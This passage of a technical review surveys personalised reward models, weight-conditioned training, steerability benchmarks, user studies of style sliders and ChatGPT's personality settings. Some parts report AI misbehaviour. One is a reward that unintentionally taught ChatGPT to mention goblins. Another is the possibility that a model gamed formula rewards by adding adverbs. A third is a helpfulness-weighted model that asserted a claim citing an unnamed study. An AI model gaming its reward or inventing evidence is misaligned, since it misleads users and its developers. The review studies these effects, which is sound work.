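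The outer loop therefore scores a starting point by how well it predicts after the personal step, even if it predicts poorly before. This idea comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general method from 2017. Adapting to a new user requires only the inner loop, which doesn't change the base functions.

For a single comparison, the inner step is

$$w_i = w_0 + \alpha\,(1-p)\,\big(\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

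where $p$ is the probability that the starting weights gave to the user's actual choice, and $\phi$ lists the scores from the base functions. Suppose there are two base functions and the user prefers the all-jokes wedding speech to the plain outline. The functions give the jokes 2.0 and 0.5, and the outline 1.0 and 2.5. With starting weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the jokes score 1.25 and the outline 1.75, so $p$ is only 0.38. The difference between the two lists of scores is $(1,-2)$, and with $\alpha=0.2$ the new weights are

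$$(0.5,\,0.5)+0.2\times0.62\times(1,\,-2)\approx(0.62,\,0.25)$$

After one comparison, the ranking has reversed. The jokes now score 1.37 and the outline 1.25, which raises the predicted chance of the user's choice to 53 per cent.

The published step sizes are much smaller, 0.001 on one dataset and 0.005 on the other. In the example, a step of 0.001 would move the weights only to about (0.501, 0.499). Steps this small can still have an effect because the outer loop can learn base functions with large outputs.

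The outer loop also gives more importance to users who are hard to fit. It multiplies each user's loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ by

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i-\tau}{\gamma}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold within the batch and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the importance rises around it. If two users have losses of 0.4 and 1.2, the threshold lies halfway between them and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the factors are 0.31 and 0.69. A high loss may mean that a user has unusual preferences, but it may also mean that the user chose carelessly, and the formula treats both alike. When Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that only the hardest 10 per cent of users stood above it, overall accuracy fell and even the hardest users did not benefit.

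### How much better the predictions became

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM contains conversations with language models, and 1,287 of its participants had enough conversations to be included, about six each. Reddit TLDR contains 40 annotators' judgements of summaries. Half the people in each dataset were "seen", meaning that their choices helped to train the shared parts. The other half were "unseen" and supplied choices only for the final adaptation. Each unseen person supplied about three conversations in PRISM or 50 comparisons in Reddit TLDR, while each seen Reddit TLDR annotator supplied 100 or 150.

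Among the baselines, GPO and VPL feed a user's earlier choices into a shared model, and SynthesizeMe turns them into a written description of the person. Most of the methods use the internal representations of Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model. The table gives the percentage of unseen users' choices that each method predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 | Reddit TLDR, 150 |
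|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1, unchanged | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One reward for all users | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| MRM with Skywork V1 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM with Skywork V2 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

MRM scores highest in every comparison, and it predicts the preferences of unseen users as well as those of seen ones. But the gain from personalisation is small. On PRISM, training a single reward for everyone adds 4.7 points to the unchanged Skywork model, and MRM with the same Skywork version adds another 0.7. MRM leads the next-best method by 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as much as it gains from switching to the newer Skywork model. Cai and colleagues mark only the results with the newer version as statistically significant. LoRe does worse on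 PRISM than a reward that ignores the user, although Bose and colleagues had reported that it predicted unseen users' preferences better than their own baselines did.

The starting point accounts for much of the result. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights independently instead, accuracy on unseen PRISM users fell from 64.9 to 63.1, below that of a single reward shared by all users. Removing the extra importance given to hard users lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Using more than two base functions brought no noticeable improvement. With two, the ranking of answers depends only on the balance between the two weights, so MRM in effect places each person on a single unlabelled scale.

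Cai and colleagues also report MRM's accuracy for the tenth of users whose choices it predicts worst. On PRISM it is 37.9 per cent, which is better than every baseline but worse than guessing. Part of this shortfall may be due to chance, since each person has few test choices. If everyone's choices were equally predictable, at 65 per cent, and each person had ten test choices, the lowest tenth would score about 37 per cent by chance. The figure therefore doesn't prove that MRM is worse at predicting the choices of a particular group of people.

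### Meta-Aligner: a network that sets the weights during training

In *Meta-Aligner* (MEAL), Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a language model together with a small network that produces a weight vector from each prompt, so the learned weights depend on the request and not on the person. The language model answers with that vector as input, reward models score the answers, and the algorithm keeps the best 70 per cent.

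The language model then learns to reproduce the kept answers, given the proposed weights. Next, the small network changes its proposals in two respects. It moves towards weights that make the kept answers more probable, and towards reference weights computed from the answers' own scores:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

With $\tau=0.5$, as in the experiments, an answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness gets reference weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The reasoning is that an answer that misses the requested balance is still a good example of some other balance. MAESTRO moves training towards the weightings at which the model scores worst, whereas Meta-Aligner moves it towards weightings that the model can follow easily.

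Meta-Aligner's small network helps only during training. In the tests, Xu and colleagues chose the numerical weights themselves, as a user would have to.

The weights enter the language model at a single place, just before the output layer:

$$\text{token scores}=W\big(h+g(w)\big)+b = (Wh+b)+W g(w)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector, $g$ is a small trainable network, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the output layer. The last term depends on the preference weights but not on the request or the text so far. If a weighting doubles the odds of "sorry" over "spray" at the start of one answer, it doubles them at every position in every answer. This control is blunt, but a small change can have a large effect, because a model that has begun with an apology will probably go on to refuse.

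Xu and colleagues tested Meta-Aligner with Qwen3-0.6B on Reddit summaries and Qwen3-4B on dialogues from Anthropic-HH. They compared average reward scores on 2,000 prompts with those of four other methods:

- MORLHF appears only in part, because of its computing cost.
- Rewarded Soups was about level on the trade-off between two measures of summary quality. Elsewhere its curves had a similar shape but mostly lower scores.
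- Rewards-in-Context sometimes reached higher scores on one objective, but its results were erratic, and raising a weight could lower the corresponding score.
- PARM lay inside Meta-Aligner's front on the dialogue trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness and between helpfulness and humour.

Xu and colleagues report these results only in plots, without hypervolumes or rank correlations, and they scored the answers with the same reward models they had used to select the training examples. In their most informative test, which compared sources of training weights, the network's proposed weights worked best, and weights computed directly from reward scores worked worse than random ones. COS-DPO and MO-ODPO use random weights, so this is some evidence that choosing training weights carefully improves results.

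In one printed example, changing the weights has the side effect of changing the model's factual claims. A user asks whether professional musicians who travel are usually unfaithful. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model calls this an exaggeration, and with equal weights it says it lacks the evidence. With all the weight on helpfulness, it says yes and cites an unnamed study in which musicians were twice as likely to have affairs.

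### From a personal reward to a different answer

MRM predicts which answer a person will prefer but does not write answers. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test generation. A provider can use a personal reward in three main ways.

The simplest way to use a personal reward is to generate several answers and show the one with the highest score. This can only select from what the model already writes. If one answer in a hundred has the style a user likes, a set of 16 will include one about 15 per cent of the time. The second way is to guide the choice of each token, as PARM does, but MRM scores complete answers, so a provider would first have to train a reward model that can score unfinished text. The third is to retrain the language model on the personal reward, which requires a separate training run and a stored set of changes for every user. Retraining also optimizes the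 reward most strongly, and because that reward may be based on three conversations, the model may learn to write answers that score well only because of errors in it.

A reward model that predicts users' choices more accurately does not necessarily produce better answers. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ranked six general reward models by their accuracy on personal choices from PRISM. They then used each model to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a small language model with PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.09 for picking and 0.14 for PPO. On their own benchmark, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.37. Ma and colleagues present these figures as strong evidence for the benchmark, but with only six models, chance could easily produce correlations of that size. MRM's gain of 0.7 points on PRISM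 is therefore very weak evidence that users would like the answers more.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, did measure both. Their method, PReF, also learns personal weights on shared base functions. With fewer than ten responses from a user, it separated preferred from rejected answers 10 to 15 per cent better than a single shared reward. The resulting answers' win rate on PRISM rose by around 10 per cent. These gains are much larger than MRM's, but the two studies measure prediction differently.

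Another option is to use the inferred weights to merge specialist models. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM) in *The Missing Coefficients*. BPM starts with equal expected weights on a set of named rewards, updates them after each choice the user makes using the Bradley–Terry model, and puts the average of the weights that remain plausible into the Rewarded Soups formula. Language models played the users and later judged the results, each following a description of a person's tastes that BPM never saw. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that BPM won after 100 choices per user.

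| BPM against | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specialists merged equally | 91.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| Best of eight answers, chosen by a personal reward | 82.5 | 67.6 | 56.8 |
| Weights that a model sets from the user's description | 59.6 | 72.0 | 58.9 |
| Unmerged base model with written rules inferred from the choices | 63.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| A DPO model trained for each user | 37.9 | 7.9 | 36.1 |

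After ten choices, BPM beat both the equal merge and picking among samples. Separate DPO training for each user did better still, but after 500 choices BPM overtook it on summaries and matched it on stories. On captions, BPM still lost 84 per cent of decided comparisons with DPO. The only human judge was one of the researchers, who judged according to two descriptions, so how well BPM would serve real users is still unknown.

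### A setting that users cannot read

Inferring the weights means that users don't have to specify them, which they may be unable to do, but it also leaves them without named weights to inspect. A person who sets humour to 0.8 and dislikes the jokes knows to lower that weight. An MRM user whose answers become too flippant has two numbers attached to unnamed functions, and can correct the answers only by making more choices. The cause may also be hard to find, because picking the all-jokes speech for being shorter changes the weights in the same way as picking it for being funny.

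More choices cannot separate the weights of two attributes that always vary together, as when the longer answer in every pair is also the funnier one. BPM reports how uncertain each weight remains, which a provider could use to decide when to ask another question. In simulations that matched its assumptions, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true values about 89 per cent of the time after 10 or 25 choices. But intervals computed without any choices were about as wide and contained the true values about as often. Ten choices therefore did not make the individual weights much more certain, although they did improve the answers.

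Preferences also depend on the occasion. A user who likes jokes in a wedding speech may not want them in a letter to the tax office, yet MRM assumes that preferences stay the same. Cai and colleagues add that it has no built-in safety limits and may reinforce people's existing biases. With stated weights, a provider can set a minimum for harmlessness, but because MRM's base functions are unnamed, the provider would not know which weight to limit and would need a separate safety check.

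Inferred weights are easier to display when the rewards have names, and a provider could show them as suggested settings for the user to change. However, BPM used 16 to 29 rewards per task, which is too many for a practical control panel. The written rules in the table are easier to read. A language model infers them from the same choices and passes them to the base model as an instruction, which users could check and edit in ordinary words. This method needs no specialist models. After 100 choices, it performed about as well as BPM on captions and stories, but clearly worse on radiology summaries. After 500 choices, BPM led on all three tasks, winning 60 to 73 per cent of decided comparisons.

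## Independent tests of whether models do what users ask along several dimensions

A user of an ordinary assistant can write "make it funnier, but keep it short" without setting any weights. If a model from standard preference training follows such instructions well, developers have little reason to train adjustable models. Most experiments so far compare adjustable methods with one another, which leaves open how well ordinary models follow such instructions. Other researchers have tested this more directly.

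### Words or trained controls

Plain instructions require no retraining, specialist models or access to a model's parameters. Users can name any dimension, including ones no developer foresaw, and add exceptions. For example, someone might want jokes in a wedding speech but none about the groom's first marriage, which a weight on humour can't specify. Some of the earlier results also support using instructions. Stating the preferences in the prompt produced most of MATO's gain, and written rules sometimes did about as well as BPM's merged specialists.

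With trained controls, developers can measure in advance what each setting does, and users can return to a setting that worked. A written request for "slightly funnier" is less predictable, and may add one joke to one speech and a dozen to another. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) tested sliders for three personality traits at different strengths, with a language model judging the answers. The sliders use activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it writes. The study excluded settings that worsened perplexity, a rough indicator of incoherent text, by more than 50 per cent. Over the remaining range, each trait became steadily stronger as the setting rose. A provider could measure the effects of preference weights in the same way.

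Two earlier comparisons favour training. CPO did better than plain DPO, and MAESTRO did better than its base model. But their prompts used tags and percentages, which suit the trained methods, so neither comparison shows how well a standard model follows instructions written in ordinary words.

### Requests as points in a space

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, a paper since published at the AAAI-26 conference, tested this by asking models to rewrite texts. They measured four attributes with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which approximates an American school year:

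$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.

Chang and colleagues rescaled each attribute so that 0 to 1 covers the middle 95 per cent of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book passages and television recaps. This range runs from grade 2.8 to 12.9 for reading difficulty and from 78 to 1,509 words for length. Each text is then a point with four coordinates, and a request specifies the point the model should move it to.

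The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 requests, for a total of 2,048. Each request changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7. The prompt described changes below 0.2 as "slightly" and changes above 0.5 as "much". Because these words are vague, the researchers sorted the requested and actual changes into the same bands before scoring them. They also spread the requests evenly over the possible combinations of changes. The test therefore gives equal weight to requests for more formal and longer text, which are common, and requests for more formal but shorter text, which are rare.

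Write $z_0$ for the original text, $z^*$ for the request and $\hat z$ for the result. The requested change is $d=z^*-z_0$. Three measures describe the outcome:

$$\text{steering error}=\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert$$

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\lvert (z^*-\hat z)\cdot d\rvert}{\lVert d\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\lVert(z^*-\hat z)_\perp\rVert}{\lVert\hat z-z_0\rVert}$$

Steering error is the distance between the requested result and the actual one. Miscalibration is the part of that distance that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. A model that changes nothing scores 1, as does one that goes twice as far as requested. Orthogonality is the share of the actual change that lies at right angles to the request (the part marked $\perp$). It equals the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, and ranges from 0, when the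 text moves only along the requested line, to 1, when it moves only at right angles to it.

### One request, two changes

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to make a news article about a talent show judge "much more informal" and to change nothing else. It returned the article unchanged. After Chang and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning to reduce its steering error, it produced a new version. The published errors imply a target of about 0.004 for formality.

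| Text | Reading difficulty | Formality | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 0.703 | 0.568 | – |
| Request | 0.703 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.703 | 0.568 | 0.564 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 0.970 | 0.000 | 0.267 |

The trained model changed formality by almost exactly the requested amount, with a miscalibration of $0.004/0.564\approx0.007$ before any sorting into bands. But reading difficulty rose by 0.267, when the user had asked for no change. The whole change has a length of $\sqrt{0.267^2+0.568^2}\approx0.628$, so orthogonality is $0.267/0.628\approx0.43$.

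The formulas show the cause. The new version describes the judge as "totally getting roasted" and adds many filler words. Adverbs rose from 4.3 to 14.2 per cent of the words, and interjections from 0.1 to 7.4 per cent, which lowered the formality score. The fillers also lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words, which added 3.9 school grades. Shorter words took off 1.2, for a net rise of 2.7. Flesch–Kincaid does not measure how familiar words are, so many readers might not find the chatty version harder to read, though they would probably notice the longer sentences.

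### How well ordinary models followed the requests

The researchers tested GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, compared with 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.770 for picking attribute levels at random. Larger models were better at judging the amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version.

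Orthogonality was hardly better in larger or newer models. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median, 0.718, an angle of 46 degrees, so a typical rewrite moved slightly further perpendicular to the requested direction than along it. For comparison, changing four attributes in a random direction would give a median of about 0.91.

Chang and colleagues treat orthogonality as a measure of side effects, but it also rises when a model changes the requested attributes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for equal increases in formality and length, and the model raises only formality. The model has changed nothing the user wanted to keep, but its change lies 45 degrees from the requested one, which gives an orthogonality of 0.71. Each request in the main test covered three of the four attributes, so such errors may account for much of the orthogonality of 0.718.

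Tests of reading difficulty and formality give better evidence of side effects. When told to change a text's difficulty, with no instruction about formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make harder texts more formal as well. It also did worse when the two attributes had to move in opposite directions, with a median steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 when they moved together. The other model families showed the same pattern. The models may have learned this link from human writing, where harder texts are often more formal. In a small statistical check on Llama 3.1 8B, however, many correlations between attributes changed sign once the researchers controlled for the original text and the instruction. They take this as preliminary evidence that the model itself adds links between attributes.

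### Better prompts and more attempts

Chang and colleagues tried ten prompt formats on Llama 3.1 8B. Some named the attributes directly, some asked the model to plan its edits first, and some added advice such as joining short sentences. Others set levels on a scale from 1 to 10, the closest equivalent to a target score. The standard prompt told the model not to change anything else. Dropping that instruction and adding specific advice cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Some formats lowered orthogonality a little, but it stayed high in all ten.

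Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt, and an orthogonality of 0.673. The model can therefore write better answers than it usually does. But doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031, so even 128 attempts, five doublings from four, must leave an error of about 0.25 or more. To use the method, a provider would also need to know the user's exact target and have a reliable formula for every attribute that matters.

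### Training on the steering error

For the reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers kept only reading difficulty and formality. Each training request named one of the two, implying that the other should stay fixed. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 rewrites for each of 3,072 requests, and training used the eight best and the eight worst. An extra term from the theory behind DPO tied the difference in log-probability between a good and a bad rewrite to the difference in their rewards. As in the target-score methods, the model learned to reach a target, but here the target was given in words.

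The next table gives averages over 1,024 requests on unseen texts. They are not comparable with the medians for four attributes. Each request concerned one of two attributes, so orthogonality here does measure side effects.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
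| Rewarded only for the right amount | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Rewarded only for avoiding side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Rewarded for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error more than halved that error and beat the best of 128 attempts. The paper's text gives an orthogonality of 0.121 after training, but its table lists that figure for the best of 128 and 0.160 for the trained model. Side effects were therefore slightly greater than before training. But this comparison makes the original model look better than it was, because it copied the text unchanged in 135 of the 1,024 cases, and a copy has no side effects. If those copies count as zero, the original model's other rewrites averaged about 0.17. The trained model never copied, so it made much larger changes with about the same proportion of side effects.

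In the rows with partial rewards, training ignored one kind of error. A model rewarded only for making the right amount of change had more than twice the side effects of the original model. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects missed the requested amount, on average, by more than the size of the requested change.

Chang and colleagues then asked the model to change both attributes at once, which it had not been trained to do. The difference in orthogonality between opposite-direction and same-direction requests fell from 0.114 to 0.005, which they interpret as more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because the same-direction requests, which had been easier, worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. The opposite-direction requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317.

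Training could still greatly improve an individual rewrite. One request was to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. The original model raised the reading level from grade 6.0 to 13.2. The trained model made the post more formal but lowered the reading level slightly, to 5.8, by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. The researchers chose this example because it showed the largest reduction in side effects.

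### From a general wish to a particular word

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, a test of how control changes as requests become more specific. It covers personality, sentiment and language features such as redundancy, with three levels of request in each domain. The first level specifies what to express, the second specifies how to express it, and the third requires a particular piece of text. For sentiment, the three requests might be "be enthusiastic", "use celebratory emphasis" and "use the word hooray".

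SteerEval has eight concepts for each level of each domain, 72 in all, with 30 test questions per concept. Language models wrote the data and trained annotators checked it. GPT-4.1 mini rated every answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the original instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which stays low if any of them is low. For example, an answer rated 4, 4 and 1 scores 2, although its ordinary average is 3.

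Xu and colleagues compared written prompts with three kinds of activation steering. DiffMean takes the average difference in activations between answers that show the concept and answers that do not. PCA uses a main direction of variation in the activations, and RePS trains the steering vector with a loss similar to those used in preference training. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three domains and the instruction-following versions of three models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

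| Method | What to express | How to express it | Particular text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| PCA | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| DiffMean | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For a general request, DiffMean and RePS work about as well as a short prompt. When the request is for particular text, DiffMean and PCA fail almost completely and RePS loses more than half its score. Prompts score near 3 at every level. The methods differ because a prompt can contain the word "hooray" and the model only has to use it, whereas a vector in the activations pushes the whole answer in a general direction. Strengthening the vector makes the concept clearer up to a point, but then the answers become less fluent and follow the original instruction less well.

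This is the best evidence here for plain instructions, and it is compatible with the rewriting test because the two tests measure different things. SteerEval rates how well an answer expresses one requested concept at a time. It does not specify an amount or check whether a more enthusiastic answer also became longer or less formal. In the rewriting test, models had to change several attributes by set amounts and keep the rest the same, and prompts worked much less well. Together, the results suggest that ordinary models are good at moving an answer in a direction a user can name, but less good at stopping at the right point or leaving other qualities unchanged.

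### What the reward models could not show

Rescoring answers with different reward models, as was done for MAESTRO, can expose a bad score, but each reward model still gives a single number without an explanation. A fixed formula lets anyone see that longer sentences caused the rise in reading difficulty. Unlike Kendall's tau, which measures only order, steering error also measures amounts. Chang and colleagues also scored attributes that a request left out, and found side effects that a plot of two requested objectives would not have shown.

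Fixed formulas also produce errors. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the formula 73 per cent of the time when judging whether a rewrite was more or less formal than the original, 84 per cent of the time for length and 67 per cent for variety of vocabulary. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by Llama, since it disagreed with the formula even on length, which is a word count. No people rated the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the formulas supplied both the reward and the final score, so the trained model could improve its score by adding adverbs. No simple formula measures humour, helpfulness or harmlessness, the objectives that most adjustable methods use.

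Neither test included MOC, MAESTRO, COS-DPO or any other model trained to take preference weights as input, which is a larger gap. The rewriting test could be used almost unchanged on methods with target scores, such as CPO, if developers trained them on its four attributes. Weights do not specify a target score for each attribute, so they would need a different test. Researchers could raise the weight on humour in steps and record how accuracy, length and reading difficulty change. They could then use written instructions to request the same changes from a standard model of the same size.

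The models are also old by now. The newest in the rewriting test, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, date from 2025, and the three in SteerEval date from 2024. Newer models may well follow requested amounts more closely, as the larger models tested already did. A reduction in side effects seems less likely, because orthogonality in the rewriting test barely changed from one generation of models to the next.

### People at the controls

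Several researchers have asked people to use or rate adjustable models, mostly ones adjusted by activation steering. The studies described here show whether people benefit from a slider when they could type a request instead, but none tested a model trained to take preference weights as input.

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had 14 people use Gemma 2 9B to plan a holiday, choose gifts, choose recipes and look for restaurants. Participants first rated their own preferences, such as budget versus luxury, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then used a different version of the chatbot for each of the four tasks. The researchers estimated how strongly each of the chatbot's answers reflected a preference by comparing it with Yelp reviews, such as those of cheap and expensive places.

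| Version | How the setting changes | Correlation between preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | No setting | 0.11 |
| Slider | The user moves it | 0.46 |
| Calibration | The user first chooses between pairs of answers | 0.59 |
| Learning | The system reacts to complaints in the chat | 0.26 |

The slider and the calibrated version matched people's preferences much better than prompting alone, but the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. A correlation of 0.46 across 14 people would not be significant, so the reported significance must come from counting several answers from each person as separate observations.

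Calibration resembles the methods that infer weights from choices, and it can produce the wrong setting, which participants then corrected through their requests. One participant's choices led to a strong setting towards budget gifts, so the participant had to keep asking for designer options. Across all participants, the calibrated setting had almost no correlation (0.04) with the preferences expressed in the answers, although the answers suited the participants. Even with a better match, ratings of satisfaction, perceived control and willingness to use the chatbot again did not differ significantly from those for prompting alone. Participants did expect the steered versions to remember their preferences better.

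*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tested sliders that a system chooses, so users do not have to think them up. The system writes 30 answers to a prompt, finds the main ways their activations differ, and has a language model name those differences. For a message about a software crash, the sliders were urgency, formality and directness. Sixteen people revised five texts with the sliders and the same five by prompting, using Qwen3.5-4B both times. When they had the sliders, they were told to rely on them instead of typing edits.

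With sliders, median mental demand fell from 5 to 2 and median effort from 6 to 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the average task took 3.2 minutes instead of 5.7. Participants gave their success a median rating of 6 both with and without sliders. All 16 said that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes. So although users can name any dimension in a prompt, they often don't think to do so.

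The participants also noticed side effects. Their median rating for the statement that sliders changed only what their labels described was 4.5, which was not reliably above the neutral 4. Thirteen of them used a view that highlighted the differences between versions. Overall, 11 preferred the sliders and five preferred prompting, a split that chance could produce.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) combines the two approaches by turning preferences written in a prompt into controls such as sliders and menus. Twelve people compared these controls with ordinary prompting. According to Mallavarapu and Gu, the study showed that such controls can make preferences easier to adjust when people already know which dimensions matter to them.

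Some studies of simpler questions have used larger samples. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people, who read texts that the researchers had steered towards six emotions. Readers perceived five of the six emotions more strongly as the steering strength increased. Above a strength of about 0.15, the texts typically became harder to understand. Automatic quality ratings followed the same trend as the human ones, which gives some support to studies that rely on automatic judges, at least for clarity.

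*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared DPO, a form of preference training, with prompting, imitation training and activation steering as ways to make a model express emotion. The human raters, who were the paper's own authors, broadly agreed with GPT-4o's judgements but saw smaller differences between the methods.

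## Observation of products: the behaviour controls users have now

On 19 December 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users four settings for the style of its answers. Users can increase or decrease ChatGPT's warmth, its enthusiasm, its use of emojis, and its use of headings and lists. These settings supplement a menu of preset personalities, such as candid and friendly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, which run to 30 October 2026, do not record that OpenAI has withdrawn the four settings.

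### Four settings with three steps each

Each setting offers "more", "default" and "less". TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* presented them as a response to complaints that GPT-5 lacked warmth, and its reviewer would have preferred sliders. A help page, OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes what each direction does:

| Setting | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
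| Warmth | Kinder, more sincere, friendly tone | Emotionally neutral tone, same length and completeness |
| Enthusiasm | More excitement, curiosity and interest | Calmer and more objective, same length and completeness |
| Headings and lists | Headings, lists and tables where they help | Fewer of these, more paragraphs |
| Emojis | Slightly more | Few in casual replies, none in informational ones, answers still complete |

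The four settings allow 81 combinations. A user can turn all four up together, whereas raising one preference weight reduces the relative influence of the others. If extra warmth makes responses worse in some other way, the control panel does not show it.

OpenAI specifies that answers should stay as long and as complete as before when users choose less warmth or enthusiasm, but it sets no such condition when they choose more. The examples on its help page all answer a request for job interview tips. The less warm answer recommends researching the company, practising answers, preparing examples, bringing questions and checking the logistics. The warmer one is also 26 words long, but it uses some of them for encouragement and leaves out the company research and the logistics. The two enthusiasm examples are also equal in length, and the more enthusiastic one omits practising answers and the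 logistics. OpenAI may have written these examples by hand to illustrate tone, so they are not evidence of how ChatGPT behaves, but they show how friendly phrases could displace advice in a short answer.

### Custom instructions, memory and a moving default

According to OpenAI, the settings change ChatGPT's style but not its capabilities. They apply to the current chat and new ones, alongside the chosen personality, saved memories and custom instructions (standing requests in the user's own words). The help page gives no order of priority among these, so if a user selects fewer emojis but has an old custom instruction to put one in every heading, it is unclear which ChatGPT will follow.

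In July 2026 OpenAI raised the maximum length of custom instructions for paying users from 1,500 to 5,000 characters. Changes to the instructions affect only future conversations, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*.

"More" and "less" are also relative to a default that OpenAI keeps changing. In January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In May it replaced the default model with GPT-5.5 Instant, which uses fewer unnecessary emojis and less formatting. A user who chose "less" for emojis months earlier may therefore get a different result from the same setting. A target score would in principle avoid this problem.

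ChatGPT also has a control with an explicit trade-off. Paying users can choose how much the model reasons before it answers, which OpenAI describes as a balance between speed and effort. Users notice the trade-off directly because they wait longer when the model reasons more.

Other developers have mostly let users describe the style they want. Anthropic introduced styles for its assistant Claude in November 2024. Users could choose a formal, concise or explanatory preset, or base a style on a sample of their own writing. In the same month, Google began letting some users of its Gemini assistant save standing preferences. Neither feature let users set numerical weights at launch.

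### Instructions, training or both

OpenAI's help page and release notes do not explain how the four settings work. A setting could add a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI could also have trained its models to respond to the settings, or it could combine the two. Nothing OpenAI has published about the settings shows that they are weights in the sense used by MAESTRO or MOC.

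OpenAI has revealed more about related features. It called the January change to the default personality a "System Prompt Update". Its developer guide, *Shaping your agent's personality*, compares ChatGPT's preset personalities to a personality written into prompt instructions. But at least one preset also involved training, as OpenAI disclosed when it investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins.

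The system prompt for ChatGPT's Nerdy preset asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and during reinforcement learning OpenAI rewarded answers that suited this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins got higher scores than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

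The habit also appeared in answers to users who had never selected the preset. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, in which answers that mentioned goblins went into later training data and made the model more likely to mention them again. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had the preset, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

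The goblins did little harm, but the mechanism could matter for any conditioned model. Experiments on adjustable models usually look for side effects in the answers given to the user who changed the setting, but here training for one option changed everyone else's answers. Developers could check for this by comparing a model's default answers before and after training it to support a new control.

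### Do the settings do what they promise?

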